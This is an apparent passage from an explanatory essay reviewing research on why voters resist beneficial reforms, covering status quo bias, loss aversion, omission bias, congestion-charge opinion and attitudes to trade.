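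Surveys show that many people doubt the standard economic view that building more homes lowers prices. Christopher Elmendorf, Clayton Nall and Stan Oklobdzija asked residents of American cities and suburbs what would happen if a region gained many new homes. Only a minority expected prices or rents to fall. Respondents did better on similar questions about other goods, so unfamiliarity with supply and demand does not fully explain their answers. Housing may seem different because people see expensive new flats go up where rents are already rising and conclude that the flats caused the increase. New buildings can also make a street more desirable, even if they lower rents across the region.

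It is less clear that these beliefs cause opposition to building. Elmendorf and colleagues found that people's answers about supply were unstable, as if they had not given the matter much thought, but they consistently blamed developers and landlords for high prices. David Broockman, Elmendorf and Joshua Kalla propose instead that people judge housing policies largely by their feelings about the groups and places involved, such as developers and big cities. Someone who dislikes developers might oppose a new block of flats and then give survey answers about rents that match that opposition. If so, persuading them that more homes mean lower rents would not make them much keener on the flats.

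## How strongly do people favour the status quo, and when is that reasonable?

People who object to a new block of flats rarely want to demolish existing ones. That can be sensible, because demolition is expensive and residents would lose their homes. But if they would also have objected to the older flats when those were proposed, they may simply favour whatever exists, which would be status quo bias. This bias does not depend on how a policy spreads its costs and benefits. It would count against the reform in the worked example, but would protect the same reform once it had been in force for a few years, just as it may now protect the US sugar programme.

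### The same choice with and without an existing option

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, students decided how a highway safety commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some saw four budgets without learning which one the commission was using. Others read that the commission already used one of the four, and chose between keeping it and moving money from one programme to the other. Each student saw only one version.

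The table shows what percentage of students chose each budget. In the last column, the existing budget was one of the other three.

| Cars / roads | When it was the existing budget | When no budget was the existing one | When another budget was the existing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 52 | 18 | 16 |
| 60 / 40 | 37 | 21 | 6 |
| 50 / 50 | 32 | 21 | 24 |
| 30 / 70 | 54 | 39 | 28 |

Every budget was most popular when it was the existing one. The groups were small, though, and the 18 percent in the first row is five of 28 students.

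Samuelson and Zeckhauser combined six such questions to estimate the size of the bias. If a share n of people choose an option when no option is the status quo, they estimated that 0.17 + 0.83n will choose it when it is the status quo, and 0.83n when another option is. Presenting an option as the status quo therefore leads about 17 percent of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else to choose it. Between two equally popular options, the existing one would win by about 59 to 41.

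In another question, students acted as water commissioners and divided scarce water between a town and nearby farms. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000 in an earlier drought, and 200,000 when the earlier amount was 300,000. A new commissioner might reasonably assume that the old one knew something about the town's needs, although the question also gave figures for those needs.

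Students answered a question about moving their firm's office. Those whose firm was in an old building valued a newer, better-located one at about 10 percent of the rent, while those whose firm was already in the newer building wanted 22 percent off the rent to leave it. Switching costs cannot explain this difference, because the new landlord would pay for the move.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the 1988 questions in two pre-registered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. They found support for the bias in three questions, on the safety budget, investments and jobs at different colleges. The results were strongest for the budget question, and some of the differences in the other two were not significant on their own. They found little or no bias in the fourth question, about the colour of a new car.

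That exception may have arisen because a buyer can change the colour of a car on order by telling the dealer, and knows exactly what the result will be. A lecturer who changes colleges has to move house and cannot be sure of liking the new job. Participants may therefore have favoured the status quo partly because they imagined costs and risks that the questions did not mention. This explanation is less convincing for the investment question, where participants were told that the taxes and fees from switching were insignificant. In the budget question, participants might have assumed that the commission had good reasons for its existing budget. Xiao and colleagues also made participants identify the existing option correctly before they chose, which may have drawn more attention to it than it would get in real life.

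Real choices can show a much larger gap. Xiao and colleagues describe research on car insurance in two neighbouring American states, where drivers could have a full right to sue after an accident or pay less for a limited right. In Pennsylvania, where drivers had the full right by default, 75 percent kept it, while in New Jersey, where the default was the limited right, only 20 percent paid more for the full one. But many drivers may never have thought about the choice, in which case keeping the default doesn't show that they misjudged it. People also don't always go along with the default. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) tried to replicate a well-known study of consent to receive health information, and found no evidence that the default answer affected whether people consented.

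### Rating a street that exists and one that is planned

In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy*, Andersson, Timmons and colleagues (2025) at Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute tested for status quo bias in opinions on a climate policy, using four experiments with 5,738 people in total. Participants read about a layout for a town, with a single one-way lane for cars on the main street, cycle lanes on both sides and a pedestrian-only square. Some read that the town already had this layout, and others that it was a proposal. Both groups then rated the layout itself, rather than the decision to build it, on a scale from 1 to 7.

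In the first experiment, participants rated the existing layout 5.5 on average and the planned one 4.7. Fewer than 10 percent rated the existing layout negatively, compared with nearly 25 percent for the planned one. The other experiments had similar results, and the combined effect size (d) was 0.49. Ratings depended more on whether the layout already existed than on whether the participant drove or cycled.

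However, the two descriptions differed in more than timing. The planned version stated that the town would turn parking spaces outside shops into bike parking, while the existing version did not mention that cars had ever parked there. Participants could also expect the plan to involve building work. A layout that a town has built and kept is also more likely to work than one it has not tried. Some of the gap may come from these differences rather than from bias.

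Andersson and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Lang and colleagues, in which people were much less willing to pay higher electricity bills to fund a new policy to reduce emissions than to maintain an existing one.

The Irish researchers explain their results with query theory. According to this theory, people form an opinion by asking themselves a series of questions, and the early questions have the most influence because memory is limited. People ask first about the advantages of something they already have, but first about the disadvantages of something they might get.

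In the third experiment, participants listed their thoughts about the town and marked each one as positive, negative or neither. Positive thoughts generally came first for 79 percent of those who had read about the existing layout and 56 percent of those who had read about the plan. In the first experiment, participants chose which questions about the layout they wanted answered. Those who had read about the plan were more likely to ask about effects on local businesses (70 percent versus 55 percent) and less likely to ask about public health (19 percent versus 29 percent).

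This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Participants listed their thoughts after rating the town, so a low rating may have led them to think of negative points. When the researchers adjusted for the ratings, the difference in thought order shrank by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant in their main analysis. But if the thoughts had caused the ratings, this adjustment would have hidden part of a real effect.

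Changing the order of the questions people ask themselves is a better test of the theory. *Partitioning default effects* (2011) reports three experiments in which people chose between cheap, inefficient light bulbs and expensive, efficient ones. People tended to prefer the default bulb, and this tendency weakened when the researchers changed the questions people asked themselves. Chambers (2023), in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*, approved a plan to repeat this research with 1,500 Americans. The new study would distinguish the effect of bulbs already fitted in a house from the effect of a response scale already set to one answer.

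Andersson and colleagues also tried describing the plan in other ways. The only description that helped presented the layout as a return to how the town was before motor traffic took over, and it closed roughly a fifth of the gap. Explaining that the planners had consulted local people, or that the plan would reduce carbon emissions, made no detectable difference.

### Do losses weigh more than gains?

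The most common explanation for status quo bias is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. If people judge a change against the status quo, what they give up will count for more than what they get, so switching to an equally good option will look like a bad deal.

Researchers measure loss aversion with a coefficient, λ, which is the size of the gain needed to balance a loss of 1. Someone with a λ of 2 would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win at least $200. A λ of 1 means gains and losses count equally.

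Suppose someone judging the worked example multiplies everyone's losses by λ. The reform brings gains of $50 million and losses of $30 million, so it will seem harmful if λ is above about 1.67. Repealing it would bring gains of $30 million and losses of $50 million, so repeal will seem harmful if λ is above 0.6. A person with a λ of 2 would therefore oppose the reform before it passed and its repeal afterwards.

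Researchers disagree about whether the average λ is above or below 1.67. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.96. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) summarises two lower figures. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found an average of 1.31 in 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data, using only experiments that offered equal-sized gains and losses and did not present the bets in order of size, and estimated 1.07, which was not significantly different from 1. The table shows what each figure would imply for the worked example, in millions of dollars.

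| Source of the estimate | λ | Apparent value of the reform | Apparent value of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | −8.8 | −68.0 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | 10.7 | −35.5 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 17.9 | −23.5 |

People would reject the reform only if the highest estimate of λ were right. Once the reform was in force, they would keep it under all three estimates, but they would also keep it with a λ of 1 (no loss aversion), because the losses from repeal are larger than the gains.

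The range of bets in an experiment can affect its estimate of loss aversion. Suppose an experiment offers gains of $10 to $40 and losses of $5 to $20, and participants judge each amount against the others in its range. A gain of $25 and a loss of $12.50 are both in the middle of their range, so participants may treat them as equal. They will then appear to weigh losses twice as heavily as gains (a λ of 2), even if they have no special dislike of losing money.

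Estimates of loss aversion also depend on who is studied. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people in three representative American samples, with real money at stake. About half were willing to accept bets that would lose them money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had classed 70 to 90 percent of people as loss averse.

Researchers also dispute whether loss aversion depends on the amount at stake. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion* lists a mixed replication by Zeif and Yechiam. They reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion with the original method, but found none for small amounts in five studies of 2,001 people that presented matching gains and losses in random order. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, reply that critics' measures may confuse loss aversion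 with other factors, such as how people weigh probabilities. They conclude that loss aversion does not depend on stake size. If the critics are right, loss aversion might apply to a worker who loses $15,000 from a reform but not to a shopper who would lose $50 from its repeal. It would then count against the reform but do little to protect it from repeal.

Loss aversion may also be a result of status quo bias rather than its cause. Someone who turns down a bet avoids a possible loss and also keeps things as they are. Gal, in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that a tendency to stay with the status quo is enough to explain the choices researchers attribute to loss aversion. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, found that people are more likely to behave as if loss averse when the safe option is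 described as the status quo. In the Irish experiments, participants who scored higher on a loss aversion questionnaire did not show a bigger gap between the existing and planned layouts.

Even if loss aversion is real, people may not always see a cost as a loss. In an earlier study of fairness, 71 percent of participants thought it unacceptable for a dealer to add $200 to the price of a car in short supply, but 58 percent thought it fair to withdraw a $200 discount. In *The Effect of Framing and Normative Messages*, Hurlstone, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) applied this idea to climate policy by asking Australians to choose how much their country should cut its carbon emissions, from nothing to 50 percent. Some participants saw the cost presented as a fall in average income below the level expected for 2020. Others saw the same cost presented as a smaller rise in income by 2020 than there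 would be without the cuts.

Participants chose larger cuts when they saw the cost as a smaller gain. The effect was modest among 120 students (r = 0.20) and smaller among 1,200 members of the public (r = 0.07). In the larger study, it disappeared among participants who could also see what other Australians had chosen.

This result may have little to do with loss aversion. A quarter of Australians wrongly believed that cutting emissions would leave them poorer than they were at the time. The chart that described the cost as a smaller gain corrected this mistake by showing both current and future income, while the other chart showed only the loss. Some participants may have accepted larger cuts because they learned they could afford them.

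### Why well-informed voters might reject a reform they would later keep

Voters can favour the status quo without making any mistake. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed how in a 1991 article, *Resistance to Reform*. In their argument, voters weigh gains and losses equally and know exactly how many people will win and lose, but some don't know which group they will be in.

Imagine 100 voters, of whom 40 know that a reform will give them 1 unit each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 unit and 40 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 has a one in three chance of gaining and a two in three chance of losing, so on average they expect to lose a third of a unit. They vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 to 40. If the government had imposed it anyway, 60 people would have gained and 40 would have lost, and voters would have chosen to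 keep it by 60 to 40.

Voters who make the opposite mistake, adopting a reform that harms most of them, can later repeal it. Suppose 40 voters know that a different reform will cost them 1 unit each. Of the other 60, 40 will gain 1 and 20 will lose 1, but none of them knows who will gain, so each expects to gain a third of a unit. The reform passes by 60 to 40 but leaves 60 people worse off, and they can then vote to repeal it. Uncertainty therefore favours the status quo overall, because voters can discover and reverse a bad reform they adopted but never learn that they would have liked one they rejected.

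Compensation could solve the problem in theory. In the first example, the 60 winners could pay the 40 losers 1 unit each and still have 20 units left to share. But after the reform the winners would be a majority and could vote to stop paying, so the uncertain voters have good reason not to rely on a promise of compensation.

How much this matters for concentrated costs depends on how many people feel at risk. Suppose the 2,000 workers in the worked example will come from a group of 100,000 people in exposed industries, and everyone else in the group will gain $50. Each of the 100,000 has a 2 percent chance of losing $15,000, so each expects to lose about $251. All 100,000 could then oppose the reform, although 98,000 of them would no longer have a reason to object once they knew who was affected. The 100,000 would still be a small minority of voters. If everyone in the country were equally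 likely to be among the 2,000, each person would expect to gain about $20, and voters who cared only about the average result would support the reform.

Fernandez and Rodrik's argument cannot explain all of the experimental results. Students dividing a highway safety budget had nothing to gain or lose personally, and still preferred whichever split already existed. But the argument does give a good reason to be careful when interpreting polls on real reforms, since a worker may oppose a tariff cut simply because they don't know whether their job is safe.

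### The reversal test

Samuelson and Zeckhauser needed two groups of people to detect status quo bias. In a 2006 article, *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to look for it in one person's argument. They suggest asking someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something whether it would be good to reduce it. If the person thinks that would be bad too, they should be able to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If they can't, they may be biased towards the status quo.

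For example, a supporter of the US sugar programme in early 2025 might have opposed both raising and lowering the support rate of 19.75 cents a pound. If that person now thinks the new rate of 24 cents is exactly right, they should be able to explain what changed, and forty years of inflation might be part of the explanation.

Bostrom and Ord were mainly interested in technologies that could make people more intelligent. Many people oppose these, but few would like everybody to become less intelligent. To test such views further, Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test. In it, a chemical is about to enter the water supply and lower everyone's intelligence, but a permanent medical treatment could raise it by the same amount. Most people would probably accept the treatment. Years later, the chemical disappears, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than they were at the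 start. Someone who would not want to reverse the treatment at that point seems to think that greater intelligence is good, which makes it hard to see why they originally opposed an increase.

Bostrom and Ord recognised that these tests can only raise a suspicion of bias. A person may have a good reason to think the present level is best, perhaps because people have adjusted it over many years. Change in either direction may also be harmful or risky. If a government lowers a tariff, some workers may lose their jobs and have to move, but if it raises the tariff, companies that use the imported product may lay off other workers. Someone who thinks the government should protect people who have planned their lives around the existing rules can consistently oppose both changes.

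Others question whether favouring what exists is a bias at all. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things even when they could replace them with something slightly better. Jacob Nebel used a similar idea in 2015 to argue that status quo bias can be rational. This idea may explain one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's own examples. The West German government had to move a small town to make way for a mine, and offered residents many plans for a new town. They chose one much like the old town, whose winding streets nobody had planned. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suspected status quo bias, since a modern layout would probably have been more efficient. But the residents may have cared more about keeping something of their town than about efficiency.

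This defence works better for towns and landscapes than for the price of sugar, which few people value for its own sake. In the double reversal test, a person might refuse to reverse the treatment because of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. Their refusal would then be weak evidence of which level of intelligence they think is best.

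### Congestion charging before and after

Andersson and colleagues note that congestion charges often become more popular once they are in force. Status quo bias could cause this, because the charge is now the existing policy. But people may also learn that the charge works better or costs them less than they expected. Or they may adapt, for example by moving closer to work or getting used to the bus, so that ending the charge would bring them little benefit.

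Stockholm is a useful case because it introduced a congestion charge, removed it and then brought it back. During a trial from January to July 2006, traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth. Only around a third of residents had favoured the charge before the trial, but in September about 53 percent of the city's voters supported bringing it back. The charge became permanent in August 2007, and by 2011 support had reached about 70 percent.

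Stockholm voted several weeks after residents had stopped paying the charge. If they had simply preferred whatever was in place that day, they would have voted against it. The change in opinion up to that point therefore looks more like learning, although seven months may have been long enough for some people to see the charge as normal. Learning seems to explain the later rise in support less well than adaptation or status quo bias, because residents had already seen the effect on traffic.

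The Swedish city of Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge in 2013 without a trial. Support rose there too, but 57 percent of voters opposed the charge in a 2014 advisory referendum, and politicians kept it anyway. The transport researchers Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and Carl Hamilton studied opinion before and after the charge began and concluded that status quo bias was the main reason support rose, because changes in people's beliefs about the charge could not explain the increase.

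Since 5 January 2025, most drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day. Governor Kathy Hochul had suspended a planned $15 charge in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start. In Siena College polls, most New York City voters opposed the charge in December 2024, but by March 2025 more wanted to keep it than to end it. Few people could have changed jobs or moved house in that time, so adaptation is unlikely to explain much of the shift. But residents could see that there was less traffic.

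The polls do not make clear whether those residents were learning or had started to favour the charge because it existed. The question also changed between polls, from introducing a charge to keeping it. The Trump administration's attempt to end the scheme in February 2025 may have made it more popular in a mostly Democratic city. Some of the new supporters may have been defending New York's right to decide as much as the charge.

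## Why do people reject reforms they expect to do more good than harm?

A New Yorker could agree that a congestion charge would benefit the city overall and still vote against it, perhaps because it would hurt people who have to drive to work. This voter knows about the spread-out benefit but doesn't think it justifies the charge.

### Voting against a beneficial law

Baron and Jurney (1993), in *Norms against voting for coerced reform*, looked for people who would vote against reforms they expected to do more good than harm. They described six reforms to 51 people, nearly all of them college students. For each reform, participants said whether they would vote for it and whether it would make people better off.

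All six reforms involved coercion. One law would ban political advertising on television, and another would require everyone to get a flu vaccine. A college rule would require infected students to gargle with a foul mouthwash five times a day during an epidemic. Two other laws would lower costs by taking away the right to sue, one after car accidents and the other over obstetricians' mistakes. The last was a tax that would double the price of gasoline to combat global warming.

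Baron and Jurney later ran a similar experiment with 249 people, who said whether each reform would do more good than harm. The table shows the percentage who supported each reform and the percentage who thought it beneficial.

| Reform | Supported it (first experiment) | Thought it beneficial (first experiment) | Supported it (later experiment) | Thought it beneficial (later experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
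| Ban on television advertising | 53 | 59 | 66 | 72 |
| Compulsory vaccination | 69 | 80 | 77 | 82 |
| Compulsory mouthwash | 66 | 88 | 75 | 82 |
| No suing after car accidents | 66 | 74 | 54 | 61 |
| No suing obstetricians | 49 | 54 | 59 | 69 |
| Gasoline tax | 47 | 58 | 60 | 69 |

In the first experiment, participants opposed a reform they considered beneficial in 13.6 percent of cases. These cases made up about a third of all votes against. The reverse, supporting a reform they did not consider beneficial, occurred in only 2.7 percent of cases. In the later experiment, the figures were 10.0 and 2.2 percent.

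The later figures are more reliable because the question in the first experiment was sometimes about a narrow group. For the advertising ban, participants judged whether members of Congress would be better off, and they could say yes while expecting voters to be worse off.

The result was more striking in an experiment between these two, where 45 of 60 participants opposed at least one reform they considered beneficial. But the researchers assumed that opponents considered a reform beneficial unless they ticked a statement that it would do no more good than harm. Some may have agreed with that statement but ticked only a different objection.

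Participants' other objections on the list varied by reform. Among those who opposed compulsory vaccination but apparently thought it beneficial, 90 percent said it would take away a choice that people ought to have, and 27 percent said it would make some group worse off. For the gasoline tax, 35 percent objected to the loss of choice, while 75 percent said some group would be worse off and 85 percent said the costs would fall unfairly. Of the six reforms, this tax is the closest to the worked example, because people who depend heavily on their cars would lose much more than others. Responses to the other reforms are better evidence of how people value freedom than of how they judge concentrated costs.

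Participants in the later experiment explained their votes in their own words. Of those who opposed the gasoline tax despite thinking it beneficial, 19 percent objected mainly to the harm it would do to some people and 22 percent to its unfairness. For every other reform, 8 percent or fewer objected mainly to harm. Between 15 and 38 percent, depending on the reform, gave no clear reason or decided that the law would not do more good than harm after all. People therefore probably knowingly rejected a beneficial reform in fewer than 10 percent of answers.

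About half of these participants voted on whether to repeal a law. Some voted for repeal even though they thought the law was beneficial. A belief that the law violated people's rights can explain those votes, but reluctance to act cannot, since repealing a law is also an act.

### The do-no-harm principle

The do-no-harm principle forbids acting in a way that harms some people, even to help others more. It treats causing harm differently from allowing it. In the worked example, a minister who followed the principle would refuse to approve the reform, because approval would harm the workers. Refusing would leave a million people poorer than they could be, but the minister would not have acted to make them poorer.

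Baron (1995), in *Blind justice*, tested whether people follow the do-no-harm principle even when they think it leads to a worse result. In one scenario, participants could change the incomes of two groups of farmers. They refused to cause harm that they judged to be smaller than the harm from doing nothing.

In another scenario, a new treatment would lower the cure rate for one group of AIDS patients and raise it by more for another, but nobody could know which group a patient belonged to. Suppose the groups are the same size and the old treatment cures half of each. If the new one cures 40 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second, a patient who doesn't know their group has a 55 percent chance of recovery instead of 50, so every patient has a reason to want the new treatment. Some participants still refused to make such a change, and some also resisted a vaccine that would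 reduce deaths overall but kill some people in an unidentifiable group.

These refusals are harder to defend than opposition to the reform in the worked example. There, the workers may know they will lose, and even someone who doesn't know could reasonably give more weight to a small chance of losing $15,000 than to a likely gain of $50. The AIDS patients face no such tradeoff, since each has a better chance of the same outcome.

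*Nonconsequentialist decisions* (Baron, 1994) suggests that people learn rules that work well in some cases and then apply them too widely. For example, a rule against harming others usually prevents damage, because hurting someone rarely saves anyone else. Someone who learned the rule without understanding its purpose may keep following it even when breaking it would save lives.

### Omission bias

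A closely related tendency is omission bias, which makes harmful acts seem worse than equally or more harmful omissions. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Why people believe vaccinating their children is worse than doing* describes the standard example, vaccination, through a study in which flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent those deaths, but its side effects would kill 5 in 10,000. Most parents chose not to vaccinate, although this would double their child's risk of dying.

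*Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, by Connolly and Reb, questions whether such studies demonstrate a general preference for inaction. One objection is that some of the studies made people balance several probabilities instead of simply choosing whether to vaccinate (summarised in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020). The vaccination example also compares a natural disease with a man-made vaccine, and people may care more about harm from human causes even when they are not choosing whether to act. Baron's *Thinking about Global Warming* describes a study in which people offered about $19 to save dolphins from pollution but only $6 to save them from a virus.

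*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) used everyday stories that avoid these problems. In one, a tennis player called John wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make the opponent ill before their match. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Most participants showed no omission bias in this story, but 10 of 33 judged the recommendation worse and none judged the silence worse (Baron and Ritov, 1994, *Reference points and omission bias*).

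Jamison and colleagues repeated this experiment in a pre-registered replication with 313 Americans. The original participants had compared several endings to each story, which might have encouraged them to look for a difference, so this time each person read only one. Participants still judged harmful acts more immoral than harmful omissions, with effect sizes (d) of 0.45 to 0.47. But they also thought that people who acted intended the harm more and did more to cause it. Some participants may have been responding to a perceived difference in motive, which would not be a bias.

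A pre-registered meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), combined 49 results from 21 samples. The average effect size (g, nearly the same as d) was 0.45, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. There was some sign of publication bias, though an effect remained after most corrections for it. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions.

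That last difference matters for policy because voters make decisions. In a laboratory experiment on generosity, *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found no omission effect in people's choices. In an earlier experiment it describes, people were more likely to be selfish by leaving a default in place when others could punish them. People may therefore prefer omissions partly to avoid blame. Similarly, *When taking action means accepting responsibility* (2021) attributes some parents' reluctance to vaccinate to the greater blame they expect if they act and their child suffers side effects.

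Fear of blame should affect politicians more than voters. Workers laid off because of a reform can name the minister who approved it, while few shoppers would blame a minister for leaving prices as they were. A voter casts one secret ballot among millions, so they have little reason to fear blame.

### Direct and indirect harm

A tariff cut lowers prices, and some factories close as an unintended by-product. In 2002, the psychologists Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron reported that people judge such indirect harm as less wrong than direct harm, even when the results are the same.

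Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, replicated two earlier scenarios in pre-registered studies. In the first, an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. The official can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20, which changes the order of the queue in the same way. In the second, a zookeeper can stop a parasite by poisoning the animals it breeds in, or by poisoning the parasite with a substance that also kills those animals. Five species die out either way.

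Participants in both replications tended to judge the direct method worse. The effect sizes (d) for the two scenarios were 0.55 and 0.41 among 46 students in Hong Kong, and 0.24 and 0.36 among 314 Americans. The original effect, averaged over eight scenarios, was 0.70. The preference therefore seems real but weaker than first reported, at least in the larger sample.

People should then object less to a tariff cut that costs 2,000 workers $15,000 each than to a special tax that takes the same amount from them. Opponents can try to make the harm seem more direct by saying that the government is sacrificing the workers. But the replications compared two harmful acts, so they did not measure how many people would accept indirect harm if doing nothing were an option.

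### When every option does some harm

Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, distinguished between wanting to do as little harm as possible and wanting to do none. They asked 380 people to choose between two plans for feeding the hungry. In one version, the first plan would feed 100 families without damaging the rainforest, and the second would feed 500 families but destroy an acre of it. In the other, the plans would feed the same numbers of families but destroy one acre and two acres, respectively.

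In both versions, the second plan fed 400 more families than the first and destroyed one more acre of rainforest. When participants could avoid destroying any rainforest, 46.1 percent chose the second plan, compared with 78.4 percent when they had to destroy at least one acre.

A study with real donations had a similar result. Its 331 participants, all registered Democrats or Republicans, chose how much to donate to groups supporting each party if they won a raffle. When they could give the other party nothing, 35.1 percent were willing to give it $1 to get their own party an extra $2. When both options gave the other party at least $2, 67.5 percent accepted the same exchange.

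Berman and Kupor argue that people who cannot keep to a rule against harm care more that the harm achieves something worthwhile. In another of their studies, participants who could not avoid harm were more likely to report this motive, though they reported it after choosing. Scope insensitivity could also contribute. If the perceived size of a loss grows with the square root of its actual size, destroying two acres seems only about 1.4 times as bad as destroying one. The second acre would then seem a smaller loss than the first, even to someone with no rule against causing harm.

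Under either explanation, opposition to a reform may depend on whether people see the existing policy as harmless. When a government has to cut its budget, every option hurts somebody, so voters may be more willing to consider which cut does the least damage for the money saved. A tariff already makes shoppers poorer, but voters who think of keeping it as doing nothing may wrongly see that choice as harmless.

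People also seem more willing to accept harm when the winners start out badly off. In *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, Engelmann and Waldmann analysed the judgments of 432 people about actions that killed ten people, animals or plants. In one story, a prime minister diverts a river to help one tribe, and ten members of another tribe die of thirst. Participants thought the action much more justified when it saved the first tribe from dying than when it improved the health of people who were already well (η² = 0.25). The number helped, which ranged from 1 to 100, had a smaller effect (η² = 0.06).

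This need not be a bias, since saving a life is worth more than improving someone's health, and better health for 100 people may not justify ten deaths. But most winners from a tariff cut resemble the healthy tribe: they are already getting by and would become slightly better off. People may find it hard to justify the workers' losses for the sake of these winners, even if there are a great many of them.

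### Do people keep to the rule when they see the conflict?

Someone who won't harm a few people to help many may be following a moral rule while accepting that it sometimes leads to worse results overall. Many philosophers defend such rules, and some argue that the people who would lose most have a special claim. If Baron and Jurney's participants held a rule like this, they did not contradict themselves, because a person can think that a law would have good results and also that nobody has the right to impose it.

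Rules can also produce better results than calculation. Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels argued in 2010 that weighing costs and benefits is reliable only when people can foresee the consequences, which they often can't. Baron had already partly accepted this point in *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments* (1993), with the example of a teacher who refuses all extension requests because trying to pick out the deserving cases would lead to more mistakes. But in *Moral rules* (2011), a blog post replying to the three critics, Baron defended the claim that judgments like refusing a vaccine are errors because they lead to more harm. The experiments also tell participants the consequences, so uncertainty is a weaker reason to follow a rule there than in real politics, unless participants doubt what they are told.

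Baron's standard is utilitarianism, the view that the best decision does the most total good for everyone affected. Baron acknowledges that most modern philosophers reject it, but argues that its critics rely too heavily on intuition. Participants who also reject it have not made a mistake by their own standards, so it is useful to know whether they would keep their rule after thinking about the benefits lost by following it.

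Baron and Jurney found some evidence in a later experiment by asking participants to explain any difference between their vote on a law and their judgment of it. Many defended their vote on grounds of rights, harm or fairness, while others gave selfish reasons or took back their view that the law was beneficial. But participants gave these explanations straight away, with little time to reconsider.

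Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, studied values that people say they would never trade for anything else. Some people say, for example, that no economic gain could justify clearing an old forest. Asking participants to think of counterexamples made some of these values less absolute. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* repeats the view that such values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That may be too dismissive, since someone who would clear a forest to save a city can still firmly refuse to clear it for cheaper furniture.

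Baron (1992), in *The effect of normative beliefs on anticipated emotions*, tested direct arguments against omission bias and similar tendencies. The arguments changed participants' decisions and how they expected to feel about them, which suggests that reasoning can sway people who hold the rules behind these tendencies. But participants may have deferred to the experimenter without being convinced. A better test would also give them the strongest argument for each rule and ask them again a few weeks later.

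## Do these biases explain opinion on trade?

Most of the experiments described so far asked about invented reforms. Trade is a real policy with a similar mix of gains and losses, and researchers have studied opinion on it in particular detail. Imports lower prices for nearly everyone, while job losses fall on particular industries and towns. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. The effect of prices on each household is much smaller than the loss of a job. Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2026), in *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?*, cite an estimate that the US tariffs introduced from 2018 reduced real income by $1.4 billion a month, or about $11 per household.

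These figures describe different policies, so they can't show whether trade does more good than harm. Most economists think it does. *Understanding of Trade* (Stantcheva, 2023) cites a panel of economists, none of whom disagreed that the long-run gains from freer trade are much larger than any effects on employment.

Public opinion is harder to summarise because answers depend on the question. Hiscox's *Through a Glass and Darkly* (2006) compared two international surveys. In 1995, about 58 percent of people in 23 Western countries favoured limiting imports to protect the national economy. In 2003, 82 percent of Americans said that growing trade was good for their country, and opponents were a minority in every country that both surveys covered.

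People can also give conflicting answers within one survey. Among Americans surveyed by Alfaro and colleagues, 57 to 62 percent wanted more limits on imports, but 64 to 68 percent wanted more free trade agreements. At least a fifth must have wanted both, perhaps with different countries in mind. When a question offered the option of leaving tariffs unchanged, about 60 percent chose it. This fits status quo bias, but people who knew little about tariffs may also have chosen that option because it seemed safest.

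### Jobs persuade people more than prices do

Hiscox asked Americans whether they favoured increasing trade, and randomly varied the introduction to the question. With no introduction, 71 percent were in favour. An introduction about job losses lowered support by 17 percentage points, while one about the benefits of trade did not raise it. In a 2006 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that hearing both introductions lowered support by 19 points, and concluded that open debate favours protectionism.

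However, Hiscox's introductions did not cleanly compare jobs with prices. According to the wording given in *Framing Anti-Foreign Bias*, the positive introduction said that trade creates jobs and lowers prices. The negative one mentioned unfair competition as well as job losses, so it may also have raised concerns about fairness.

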